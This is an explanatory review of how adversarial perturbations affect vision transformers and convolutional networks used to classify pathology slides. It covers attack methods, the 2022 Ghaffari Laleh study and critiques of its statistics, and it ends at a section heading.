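# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks in computational pathology

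## How networks classify tissue slides and how they are attacked

Computational pathology uses software, today mostly neural networks, to extract diagnostic information from digitised slides of tissue. A network may sort kidney tumours into subtypes, find metastases in a lymph node or estimate a patient's prognosis, and commercial products for such tasks are already on the market. Like other image classifiers, these networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are computed changes to an image that are too faint for a pathologist to notice but can make the network give a wrong answer.

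Computational pathology mostly uses two families of network. Convolutional networks (CNNs) apply small learned filters across an image, while vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into squares and relate the squares to one another. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, reported that transformers withstand adversarial perturbations far better than CNNs, and argued that large-scale clinical use should therefore rely on transformers. The opposing view is that the gap comes from training and from the design of the tests. Judging between these views requires knowing how networks turn a slide into a diagnosis and where an attacker can interfere.

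### From tissue to slide label

A thin section of tissue is almost colourless under the microscope, so a laboratory stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue to purple, and eosin turns cytoplasm and connective tissue pink. A scanner then photographs the section, commonly at 0.5 or 0.25 micrometres per pixel. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres on a side becomes an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion pixels. Standard image networks cannot process a whole-slide image of that size at once.

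Software therefore cuts the slide into small squares, or tiles. (Many papers call these patches, which makes them easy to confuse with the much smaller patches into which a transformer divides each tile.) Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, who worked with slides of kidney and stomach cancer, used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each tile covered a square of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre wide. They used an edge detector to discard blurry tiles and empty background. They also adjusted the colours with the Macenko method, because two laboratories that stain the same tissue rarely produce the same shade of purple. They then drew 100 tiles at random from each slide. The survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) lists software for three other methods of colour normalisation, named after Ruifrok, Reinhard and Vahadane.

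A network needs a correct label for each tile it trains on, but a pathologist's report gives only one diagnosis for the whole case, such as "papillary carcinoma", without marking which parts of the slide justify it. Outlining tumours by hand on hundreds of slides takes experts a long time. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues instead gave every tile the label of its slide, which is known as weak supervision. Some of these labels are misleading, since a tile of healthy kidney from a papillary case is still labelled "papillary". The method works anyway because healthy tissue appears under all the labels, while papillary structures appear mostly under one.

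For a new slide, the network scores each of the 100 tiles, and the software averages the scores into a single result. Combining the tile scores is called aggregation. Averaging is the simplest method, while other methods learn how much weight to give each tile.

Some studies instead use labels for individual tiles. For the tumour-detection experiments in *A comparative study between vision transformers and CNNs in digital pathology* (Deininger, Stimpel and colleagues, 2022), pathologists had outlined the tumours, so each tile's label described that tile. If an attack flips the prediction for such a tile, the network has made a definite error about that piece of tissue. Under weak supervision, a flipped tile prediction is harder to interpret, and it matters clinically only if the average across tiles changes.

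### How the two kinds of network process a tile

The standard CNN is the ResNet, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced for ordinary photographs. In the 50-layer version, with an input of 224 by 224 pixels and three colour values per pixel, the first layer has 64 filters, each a grid of learned weights 7 pixels wide. The layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products, moves the filter two pixels along and repeats. A filter whose weights match a dark edge therefore gives a large number wherever the tile has such an edge. The result is 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. Four stages of further convolutions shrink the maps to 7 by 7 and increase their number to 2,048. The network then averages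 each map to one number, and a last layer converts the 2,048 numbers into a probability for each class.

The convolutions come in blocks of two or three layers, and each block computes

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F stands for the convolutions. The added x is a shortcut past the layers, so that the block has only to learn a correction to its input. He and colleagues needed this because deeper networks without shortcuts had become worse. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs, a plain 34-layer network made 28.54% errors against 27.94% for an 18-layer one; with shortcuts the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%.

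In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Their network divides an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of width P, so a 224-pixel tile with 16-pixel patches yields 196. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. The network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position to each patch vector, and places one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

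The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 of them in the "Base" size. Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, computes a weighted mixture of all 197 vectors for each vector, with weights based on a learned measure of how well their contents match. The second, a small two-layer network, transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its output to its input, as the shortcuts in a ResNet do. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token, which by then contains information from the whole tile.

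A CNN is built to combine neighbouring pixels first and apply the same filters everywhere, whereas a transformer can relate opposite corners of the tile in its first layer but has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Transformers therefore tend to need more training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size, and that they matched or beat the best CNNs only after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images. Because transformers used in practice have usually had extensive pretraining, comparing one with a CNN can easily mean comparing their pretraining as well as their designs.

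### From CNNs to foundation models

Early work in computational pathology mostly used CNNs, and in 2022 transformers offered little gain in accuracy. Deininger and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with a small transformer, DeiT-Tiny, on five tile-level tasks. The transformer did slightly better on three of the four tumour-detection tasks, and the ResNet did slightly better on the fourth and on distinguishing tissue types. To reach these results, the transformer needed a special optimiser that slowed its training to 117 images per second, compared with 250 for the ResNet.

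Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on tiles from many slides without diagnostic labels, for instance by requiring that two altered copies of the same tile produce matching features. Other groups then run their own tiles through the unchanged network, keep the output vector as a description of each tile, and train only a small classifier or an aggregation step on top. This lets a hospital with a few hundred labelled slides use features learned from many thousands. Most of the recent image encoders in pathology are variants of the vision transformer, according to *THUNDER*, a benchmark of 23 foundation models (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025). CNNs now serve as baselines; for example, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) compares twelve pathology foundation models with ResNets.

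Reusing one feature extractor across many diagnostic tools also concentrates risk, because a perturbation that corrupts its features can impair all of the tools, even if their classifiers differ.

### Adversarial perturbations

Let x be a tile, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large:

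maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε, called the perturbation budget, limits the largest change to any single colour value, which is the L∞ norm of the perturbation. With ε = 2 grey levels on the usual 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 2. Many programs rescale images to run from 0 to 1, where one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so readers need to know the units to interpret a published ε. Some papers limit the root-mean-square change or the number of altered pixels instead of the largest change.

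*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why such small changes matter. If a unit in the network adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. This change grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, even though each shift stays the same size. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so a network can tolerate a grainy scan and still fail under a perturbation nobody can see. For weights of equal size, the typical effect of noise grows only with the square root of n. A 224-pixel tile has 150,528 pixel values, so the attacker's perturbation has about 388 times the effect of the noise.

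From this reasoning Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises, and the attack takes one full step that way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

One step suffices only if the loss rises in a more or less straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

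xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. If a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 2, α = 1 and a gradient that stays positive, its value rises to 121, 122 and then 123, which the projection sets back to 122. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

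Four other attacks recur in the pathology literature:

- **FAB**, by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- **Square Attack**, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, alters square blocks at random positions and keeps each alteration that brings the network closer to an error, without using gradients.
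- **AutoAttack**, by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack.
- **AdvDrop**, by Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise.

AutoAttack is needed because PGD can fail unnoticed. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. The network then appears robust even though adversarial perturbations for it exist, which is called gradient masking. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, 13 had an accuracy under attack over 10 percentage points lower than their papers had reported. If two architectures are compared using PGD alone,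 a difference in their accuracy may therefore partly reflect how well PGD works on each.

### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute its gradients, which FGSM, PGD and FAB all require. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, as a customer of an online diagnostic service might. Square Attack uses the output probabilities, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Other query attacks use only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker may not see any of the target's outputs. They compute the perturbation on their own network, called the surrogate, and apply it unchanged to the target, hoping that both networks have the same weaknesses.

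The literature uses "black-box" for both query attacks and transfer attacks. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested six attacks, and the one they describe as black-box, Square Attack, is a query attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term for transfer attacks in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They computed one fixed noise pattern on the foundation model UNI2-h and added it to tiles for other models, without using those models' weights or gradients. The accuracy of one of these models, Virchow2, fell from 97.23% to 25.52%.

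A failed Square Attack is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed transfer attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not hinder it, and it can find weaknesses that PGD misses because of masking. Masking can still mislead query attacks that estimate the gradient from small differences between outputs, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out. A transfer attack may fail only because the surrogate and target differ, and an attacker with a better surrogate, or with the target's weights, could still succeed.

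### Measuring the damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images whose prediction changes, but researchers calculate it differently. Suppose a network classifies 8 of 10 tiles correctly and an attack turns 4 of those 8 into errors. The ASR is 40% if counted over all tiles and 50% if counted over only the tiles that were classified correctly before the attack. The error rate under attack, which some papers may report instead, is 60% because it includes the two original mistakes. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues write that an attack succeeds if the "prediction score" for the perturbed image changes. Taken literally, this would count almost every attack as a success, but some of their rates are as low as 2%, so they must mean the predicted class.

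The other common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two tumour slides score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy slides score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The tumour slide scores higher in five of the six possible tumour-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that tumour slides almost always score lower than healthy ones, which rarely happens by chance but is what a successful attack produces.

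An attack can flip predictions without changing the AUROC. If it halved all five scores, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but with a cut-off of 0.5 three of the five predictions would flip, for a success rate of 60%. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues calculated the success rate on single tiles and the AUROC on patients after averaging over each patient's tiles. For the three kidney-cancer subtypes, they used a micro-averaged AUROC, which pools all combinations of patient and subtype, treating each as a separate yes-or-no case.

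### The first demonstration on tumour tiles

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) applied these methods to pathology in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, which they describe as the first systematic evaluation of its kind. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish breast tissue tiles containing at least five tumour cells from tiles containing none. It performed well, with an AUROC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 89%. But white-box PGD attacks flipped every prediction, even when limited to changes of half a grey level, the smallest that can survive rounding to whole levels.

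The group then computed a single perturbation from the training tiles and added it to tumour tiles not used to compute it. The network had classified 376 of these tiles correctly, but with the perturbation added it classified 319 of them (84.8%) as "no tumour". This result is more worrying in practice because an attacker could prepare such a pattern once and add it to every image that passes through a system.

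In two rounds, a pathologist labelled 20 tumour tiles with and without perturbations computed for each tile. The pathologist recognised 17 of the originals in the first round and 18 in the second, and 18 of the perturbed versions in both. The sample is small, but the results do not suggest that the perturbations hid anything from a human reader. Foote and colleagues also checked saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps had picked out the tumour cells before the attack, so a convincing map did not show that the network was robust.

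The next year, the group published *REET* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2022), a software package for robustness tests. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* builds its tests on this package. The 2021 experiments used one small CNN and one type of tissue, and did not include a transformer.

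## The evidence that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks

The study that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in September 2022 makes the strongest case for transformers in pathology.

Their argument starts with two commercial products that predict cancer patients' survival from slides, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal. Judging by public information, both probably run on CNNs, and a wrong result could be lethal. Developers can harden a CNN by training it on attacked images, but the group believes this requires knowing in advance which type of attack to expect. A network that resisted attacks after ordinary training would avoid this problem. If it were also as accurate as a CNN, hospitals would lose nothing by choosing it.

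### The design of the 2022 study

The main task was to sort renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer, into its clear cell, papillary and chromophobe subtypes. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their networks on slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, and tested them on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. The second task was to separate diffuse from intestinal stomach cancer, excluding mixed and indeterminate cases. For this task, they trained the networks on 191 TCGA patients and tested them on 249 from Bern. Testing on another hospital's slides helps reveal whether a network has only learned the look of the training slides.

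The study compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with a vision transformer that represents each tile as 768 numbers. As a control, the group added BiT (Big Transfer), a modified ResNet-50 with more parameters and more pretraining data. The group made the training classes equal in size by discarding surplus tiles at random, and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

Without an attack, the two main networks performed about equally well. On kidney cancer, the ResNet reached a mean AUROC of 0.960 and the transformer 0.958 (p = 0.98). On stomach cancer, the harder task, they reached 0.782 and 0.768. The tiles with the highest scores showed tissue patterns typical of each subtype, so the networks had apparently learned real pathology. The results under attack are easier to interpret because neither network was better at the task to begin with.

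### Results under PGD

The group attacked both networks with PGD at three strengths, all far below the level at which a blinded doctor began to notice noise. The table gives the mean AUROC per patient. The grey levels are for an assumed pixel range of 0 to 1.

| ε | Grey levels | ResNet, kidney | ViT, kidney | ResNet, stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
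| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

At the highest attack strength, the ResNet's AUROC on kidney cancer fell by 0.531 to 0.429, which makes it useless for identifying the subtype. The transformer's fell by 0.131, about a quarter as much, to 0.827. That is a real loss for a diagnostic tool, but the transformer's scores still carry information about the subtype.

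The ResNet did even worse on stomach cancer, where the strongest attack completely reversed its ranking of the patients. This is probably because its predictions on this task were less confident even before the attacks, so smaller changes could reverse them. The transformer again did significantly better, with p ≤ 0.01 at all three attack strengths.

For kidney cancer, the statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared the five ResNet runs with the five transformer runs in t-tests and obtained p = 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01 from the weakest attack to the strongest. They call the transformer "significantly more robust" throughout, although 0.06 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They also did not correct for running several tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here three, which gives 0.017, and only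 the result for the strongest attack falls below that.

A p-value no smaller than 0.01 is also odd for a difference as large as that between AUROCs of 0.429 and 0.827. With five runs per model, it implies that the ResNet's AUROC had a standard deviation of roughly 0.26 across runs, compared with 0.032 for the transformer. Some of the ResNets must have withstood the attack far better than others, although they differed only in their random seed. All runs used the same 249 patients, so the tests measure how much the result depends on chance in training, not how much it would change with other patients.

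### Other attacks and the larger CNN

PGD might be especially effective against CNNs, so the group ran five other attacks on 450 kidney tiles. The next table shows the attack success rate (the share of tiles whose predicted class changed) for three of the six attacks.

| Attack | ε | ResNet | BiT | ViT | ResNet ÷ ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00025 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% | 6.5 |
| PGD | 0.00075 | 34.7% | 33.8% | 7.3% | 4.7 |
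| PGD | 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% | 3.5 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00025 | 13.6% | 19.8% | 2.0% | 6.8 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00075 | 33.1% | 44.4% | 6.4% | 5.1 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0015 | 48.7% | 56.9% | 13.3% | 3.7 |
| Square | 0.00025 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 9.6 |
| Square | 0.00075 | 13.6% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 6.8 |
| Square | 0.0015 | 24.0% | 15.8% | 3.1% | 7.7 |

FGSM and FAB gave similar ratios, between 3.6 and 6.3. The attacks therefore succeeded least often against the transformer in every comparison here. This is a strong result, but it does not justify the abstract's claim that transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust", because no ratio reaches even one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. The largest ratio, 9.6, also rests on very few tiles. The attack flipped about three of the transformer's 450 predictions and 26 of the ResNet's, so one more flip for the transformer would lower the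 ratio to 6.5.

The Square results matter most here because they rule out gradient masking as the only reason for the transformer's advantage. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) found a similar advantage on ordinary photographs with Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class and tries to shrink a perturbation while keeping the prediction wrong. On 100 images, the final perturbation averaged 3.98 for a Base-size transformer, more than twice the 1.74 for a ResNet-50, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes (the L2 norm).

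AdvDrop, the attack that removes detail, is the exception in the pathology study. Its three settings flipped 56% to 69% of the ResNet's predictions and 45% to 62% of the transformer's. The transformer did better at every setting, but the ResNet's share of flipped predictions was at most 1.5 times as high.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues included BiT, a larger CNN with more pretraining, to answer the objection that the transformer might owe its robustness to its size or its larger pretraining set. If it did, BiT should also be more robust than the ResNet. They report that BiT was even more vulnerable, but their results are more mixed than that. Excluding AdvDrop, attacks succeeded more often against BiT than against the ResNet in nine of fifteen comparisons, less often in five and equally often in one, and BiT was clearly more robust than the ResNet against Square Attack. Still, BiT did worse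 than the transformer in all fifteen comparisons, which is enough to answer the objection in its simple form.

Work on photographs supports the same conclusion. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked two versions of ResNet-50 with PGD at a budget of 0.26 grey levels. Accuracy under attack was 24.7% for the version pretrained on 940 million images and 28.2% for the version trained only on ImageNet. Benz and colleagues did the reverse, removing the extra data from the transformer. Under PGD at 0.3 grey levels, the error rate, including images misclassified before the attack, was 63.6% for a transformer pretrained on a larger collection, 68.3% for one trained on ImageNet alone, and 86.3% for a ResNet-50. The amount of pretraining data therefore does not explain the gap, but none of these comparisons held the rest of the training procedure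 fixed.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the attack

However many attacks a network survives, a stronger one may exist. Shao and colleagues therefore also used randomised smoothing, a method that proves a lower limit on robustness. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, lets a second network remove as much of the noise as it can, classifies every copy and takes a vote. If one class wins the vote clearly, no small perturbation can overturn it. The guaranteed radius is

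R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.32. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.32 can then change the result.

Shao and colleagues could guarantee correct answers on 39.7% of photographs for a small transformer and 26.8% for a ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.5, which corresponds to changing every colour value of a 224-pixel image by about a third of a grey level. This result favours the transformer without relying on any attack. But the guarantee covers the whole procedure of noise, denoising and voting, and the transformer was more accurate with noise and denoising even without an adversary, at 64.8% against 47.8% for the ResNet. That 17-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap at a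 radius of 0.5, so much of the transformer's lead may reflect how well it classifies denoised images.

### What differed inside the networks

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues looked for reasons for the transformer's advantage and found four differences. The most direct concerns the gradient of the loss, which was consistently smaller for the transformer. For a small perturbation the loss changes almost in proportion to the gradient, so the most an attacker can add to it is approximately

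ΔL ≈ ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

If the absolute gradients of a tile add up to 1,000 and ε is 0.0015, the loss can rise by 1.5. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so this rise lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.20. If there are three classes, that guarantees an error. With gradients half as large, the loss can rise by only 0.75, which lowers the probability to 0.43, and that may still be the highest of the three.

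Small gradients and resistance to very small perturbations are therefore almost the same property, so measuring one does not explain the other. It is not known why the transformer has smaller gradients. Small gradients can also be a symptom of gradient masking, though the Square Attack results make that unlikely here. Shao and colleagues also ran PGD on photographs with more and more steps. The loss levelled off at a lower value for a small transformer than for a ResNet-18, so stopping the attack too early does not explain the difference.

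The transformer's perturbations also followed the borders of its patches, while the ResNet's had no such pattern. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that working with patches gives the transformer features with less information about lines and edges, and that this makes it less sensitive to fine-grained noise. The pattern alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because a transformer passes each patch through a linear map as one block, which may produce the pattern whatever features the network has learned. Benz and colleagues saw the same square pattern in a toy experiment with only two training images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe, and attributed it to the division into patches.

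A toy experiment by Benz and colleagues suggests another possible cause. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it recognises a stripe in any position, and the attack on it covered the whole image with stripes. A fully connected network, which has neither convolution nor attention, learned only the central stripe. Fooling it took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 25.1, close to the transformer's 27.8 and about twice the CNN's 12.6. The difference in robustness may therefore come more from a weakness of convolution than from a strength of attention. However, Benz and colleagues call the link vague, and the experiment used only two images, which is very little evidence.

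For the third comparison, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues took the features that each network computes just before its final classification, 2,048 numbers per tile for the ResNet and 768 for the transformer, reduced them to two dimensions, and plotted the 150 highest-scoring tiles. In the transformer's plot, tiles of the same cancer subtype lay closer together and the subtypes lay further apart than in the ResNet's, and an attack disturbed this arrangement less. Wide gaps between the classes could well protect a network, since an attack has to move a tile further to change its class. But a two-dimensional plot can omit much of the structure in the full set of features, and the highest-scoring tiles are the easiest to classify. The comparison after the attack adds little, because the predicted class depends directly on these features, so an attack that changes more of the ResNet's predictions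 must also have moved more of its tiles.

Finally, the group used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions on which a prediction most depends. The ResNet's maps tended to highlight one region of a tile, and the transformer's several. Under attack, the highlighted area in the ResNet's maps spread over large and possibly irrelevant regions, while the transformer's maps did not visibly change.

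All four findings are correlations. The group compared trained networks without changing anything inside them, so any of the four could be a cause of robustness, a consequence of it or a by-product of something else. A causal test would need to change one property, such as the distance between the classes, keep the architecture the same and repeat the attacks.

### The high-frequency explanation

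The idea that transformers rely less on lines and edges came from earlier work on photographs, which described it in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths, from broad waves (low frequencies) that carry gradual changes, such as the overall shape of a gland, to narrow waves (high frequencies) that carry fine detail, such as the sharp edge of a nucleus. According to the high-frequency explanation, CNNs learn to use fine detail that happens to correlate with the correct label, attackers can alter this detail with very faint changes, and transformers use less of it.

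Shao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed a PGD perturbation for each image, removed either the high or the low frequencies from the perturbation, and added the rest to the image. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a Base-size transformer at two perturbation budgets.

| Part of the perturbation kept | Grey levels | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
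| no attack | 0 | 77.6% | 75.7% |
| low frequencies | 0.26 | 75.0% | 71.9% |
| low frequencies | 2.6 | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| high frequencies | 0.26 | 47.7% | 66.3% |
| high frequencies | 2.6 | 3.3% | 33.4% |
| everything | 0.26 | 28.2% | 48.9% |
| everything | 2.6 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

When the budget rose from 0.26 to 2.6 grey levels, both networks lost 16 percentage points to the low-frequency part of the attack. The ResNet lost 44 points to the high-frequency part and the transformer lost 33, so the transformer's advantage was almost entirely in the high frequencies.

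Benz and colleagues tested the networks on filtered images, without any attack. Removing fine detail reduced the accuracy of CNNs more than that of transformers, while removing broad shapes and keeping the detail reduced the accuracy of transformers the most. This agrees with the result on perturbations and shows that the networks use different information for ordinary recognition.

Filtering is an intervention, so these experiments show which part of an image or a perturbation affects each network, but they do not show that the architecture is the reason. The most useful evidence on that question comes from a hybrid that Shao and colleagues tested, in which a ResNet processes the image and passes its feature maps to the transformer. The hybrid and the plain transformer were pretrained on the same 14 million images. The hybrid was more accurate on clean images (84.0% against 75.7%) but kept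 only 7.3% accuracy against the high-frequency perturbation at 2.6 grey levels, where the plain transformer kept 33.4%. Under AutoAttack at 0.26 grey levels, the hybrid kept 27.7% against 39.8%. Adding convolutions to a transformer therefore seems to make it vulnerable in the way CNNs are. The test is imperfect because the group used published networks whose developers had tuned each one separately.

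In the same experiments, Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within small windows, had lower accuracy than the ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 0.26 grey levels (7.9% against 13.2%). Testing with PGD alone would have hidden this weakness, because Swin's accuracy under PGD at that budget was 40.0%. Some pathology foundation models use Swin or combine a CNN with a transformer, according to the 2026 review *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*. A recommendation to use transformers would include these designs, although the evidence from photographs does not favour them.

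Training made a large difference too. Shao and colleagues tested a Base-size transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. It kept 59.8% under the same AutoAttack, 20 points more than the ordinary version with the same architecture. The gap between the ordinary transformer and the ResNet-50 was 27 points.

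Later work has found that transformers have a weakness at lower frequencies. Shao and colleagues applied their filter after the attack, so it kept whatever low-frequency changes PGD had happened to make rather than searching for the most harmful ones. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) built attacks that alter an image's frequencies directly, by changing the strength of each wave pattern or shifting its position, known as its phase. They found that transformers rely more than CNNs on phase and low frequencies, so attacks on these can harm transformers more. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of such work, describes CNNs as relatively stable when an attacker changes the phase, while transformers lose much of their accuracy even if the changes are imperceptible.

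Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a similar view with standard attacks on small photographs. They blurred the attacked images heavily and then restored the finer frequencies step by step. CNNs classified the heavily blurred attacked images about as well as equally blurred clean ones, and the attack worked only once the middle and high frequencies were restored. Transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies. With all frequencies restored, the accuracy of both kinds of network fell to zero at the attack budget of 8 grey levels.

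The AdvDrop results from pathology also fit poorly with a simple version of the high-frequency explanation. AdvDrop removes fine detail, which should do little harm to a transformer that needs little of it, but the attack flipped at least 45% of the kidney-cancer transformer's predictions, three times the rate of PGD at its highest strength. The rates are not directly comparable because the two attacks have different kinds of budget, but the transformer clearly depended on some of the detail that AdvDrop removed.

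### Attacks aimed at attention

PGD and similar attacks were developed when almost all image networks were CNNs. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suspected that transformers looked robust partly because nobody had designed an attack for them. They concentrated the whole perturbation on a single patch, since attention allows every patch in a transformer to influence every other patch.

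Patch-Fool first adds up the attention that each patch receives from all the others in the fifth layer, and picks the patch with the highest total. It then changes the pixels of this patch over 250 steps to increase both the classification loss and the attention that the other patches give to the altered one. If the two objectives conflict at some step, the loss takes priority. The attack sets no limit on how far a pixel may change, but it alters only one of the 196 patches.

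Fu and colleagues compared ResNets with DeiT, a family of transformers trained on ImageNet alone, on 2,500 photographs. Under PGD at 0.26 grey levels, the small DeiT was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than a ResNet-50, but it was 16.3 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 when Patch-Fool altered one patch. Because ResNets have no attention, Fu and colleagues chose the patch with the largest gradients for them. The difference was much smaller between the largest models. Even without its attention term, Patch-Fool left the Base-size DeiT with 22.1% accuracy and a ResNet-152 with 22.6%.

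Limiting how far the pixels of the chosen patch could change showed where the order reverses:

| Largest change within one patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 grey levels | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32 grey levels | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128 grey levels | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The number of altered pixels had a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues allowed changes to about 25 pixels in a single patch (0.05% of the image), DeiT's accuracy was 69.0% and the ResNet's was 57.0%. At 0.5%, nearly the whole patch, DeiT's accuracy fell to 7.9% and the ResNet's to 24.0%. When the same 0.5% was spread over the entire image, DeiT was again more accurate, although both networks were close to zero. Transformers thus resisted weak or scattered changes better than convolutional networks did, but resisted strong, concentrated changes less well.

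Fu and colleagues found that PGD barely changed the attention maps of DeiT, whereas Patch-Fool changed them greatly. The steady Grad-CAM maps under PGD in the pathology study therefore do not show that the model would resist an attack that targets attention.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) gives more direct evidence that attention is the weak point. DeiT was more robust than a ResNet to naturally corrupted patches, because it attended little to them, but significantly less robust to adversarial patches, which drew its attention. Smoothing the attention made the transformer more robust to adversarial patches. This is a causal test, which the pathology study lacks, because it changes the suspected mechanism and measures the effect. However, it explains a vulnerability of transformers but not their resistance to faint noise.

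Patch-Fool does not overturn the 2022 result for faint perturbations. Fu and colleagues also ran PGD, AutoAttack and another standard attack, and the transformers did better than CNNs of similar size under all three. Patch-Fool does refute the broader claim that transformers are inherently robust, and *AMGAA*, a 2026 paper on attacking transformers, still calls it controversial whether they are consistently more robust than CNNs.

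The threat from an attack like Patch-Fool in pathology depends on whether anyone examines the tiles closely. A pathologist who did would probably notice a small square of noise in an altered tile. But if a network divides a tile a quarter of a millimetre wide into 14 rows of 14 patches, each patch is only about 18 micrometres wide, roughly the width of a large cell. Software that processes thousands of tiles per slide also does not normally show each one to a person.

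## The argument that training, not architecture, explains the difference

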